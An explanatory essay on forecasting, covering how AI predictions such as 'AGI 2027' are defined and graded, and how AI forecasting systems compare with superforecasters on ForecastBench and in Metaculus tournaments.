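Clear definitions are the easiest way to improve forecasts. The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next twelve months and then grades them. In a Korean analysis, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (November 2026) counts two correct, five partly correct and three wrong among last year's ten predictions. Some grades were generous. For example, the report marked as correct a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, because Kimi K3 led a ranking for web development.

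The final prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", and Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade it because it doesn't define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and its median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2050. People therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, which reduces the damage if one definition turns out to be poor.

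Even carefully defined forecasts can be misreported. The panel also asked experts which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid progress, would best match 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, noticed that the Institute had reported the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, although experts had been asked which one would fit best. The Institute agreed to correct this. Forecasters can learn from forecasts with clear definitions and short ranges, and they can repeat them every year with the same wording, as AI Impacts does.

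### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now use AI to make forecasts, and those forecasts are improving quickly. How well AI systems predict events in general is separate from how well anyone predicts AI. The main test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which uses a regularly renewed set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so training data can't contain them. Half concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains that the organisers adjust each score for difficulty because forecasters answer different questions at different times.

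In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Months earlier, panel members had predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on this test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Many panel members added that an early win would mean little.

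Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the claim. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human scores date from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 entrants and found that none reliably beat the market price they had seen, and neither did the superforecasters' median.

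Metaculus runs a more recent comparison in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions during the same months. A score of zero means the two teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Shared questions | AI team's score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

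The gap nearly closed within a year, though nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. This clear improvement came without equations for the events being forecast. It relied on better models, hundreds of questions whose answers were known within months, and an unchanged scoring rule.

But most of those questions weren't about AI, and all of them had answers within about five months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two such systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, doubts that skill on short questions carries over to one like this, and admits that he also dislikes the answer. Some evidence supports his doubt. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, and these systems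 now roughly match superforecasters.
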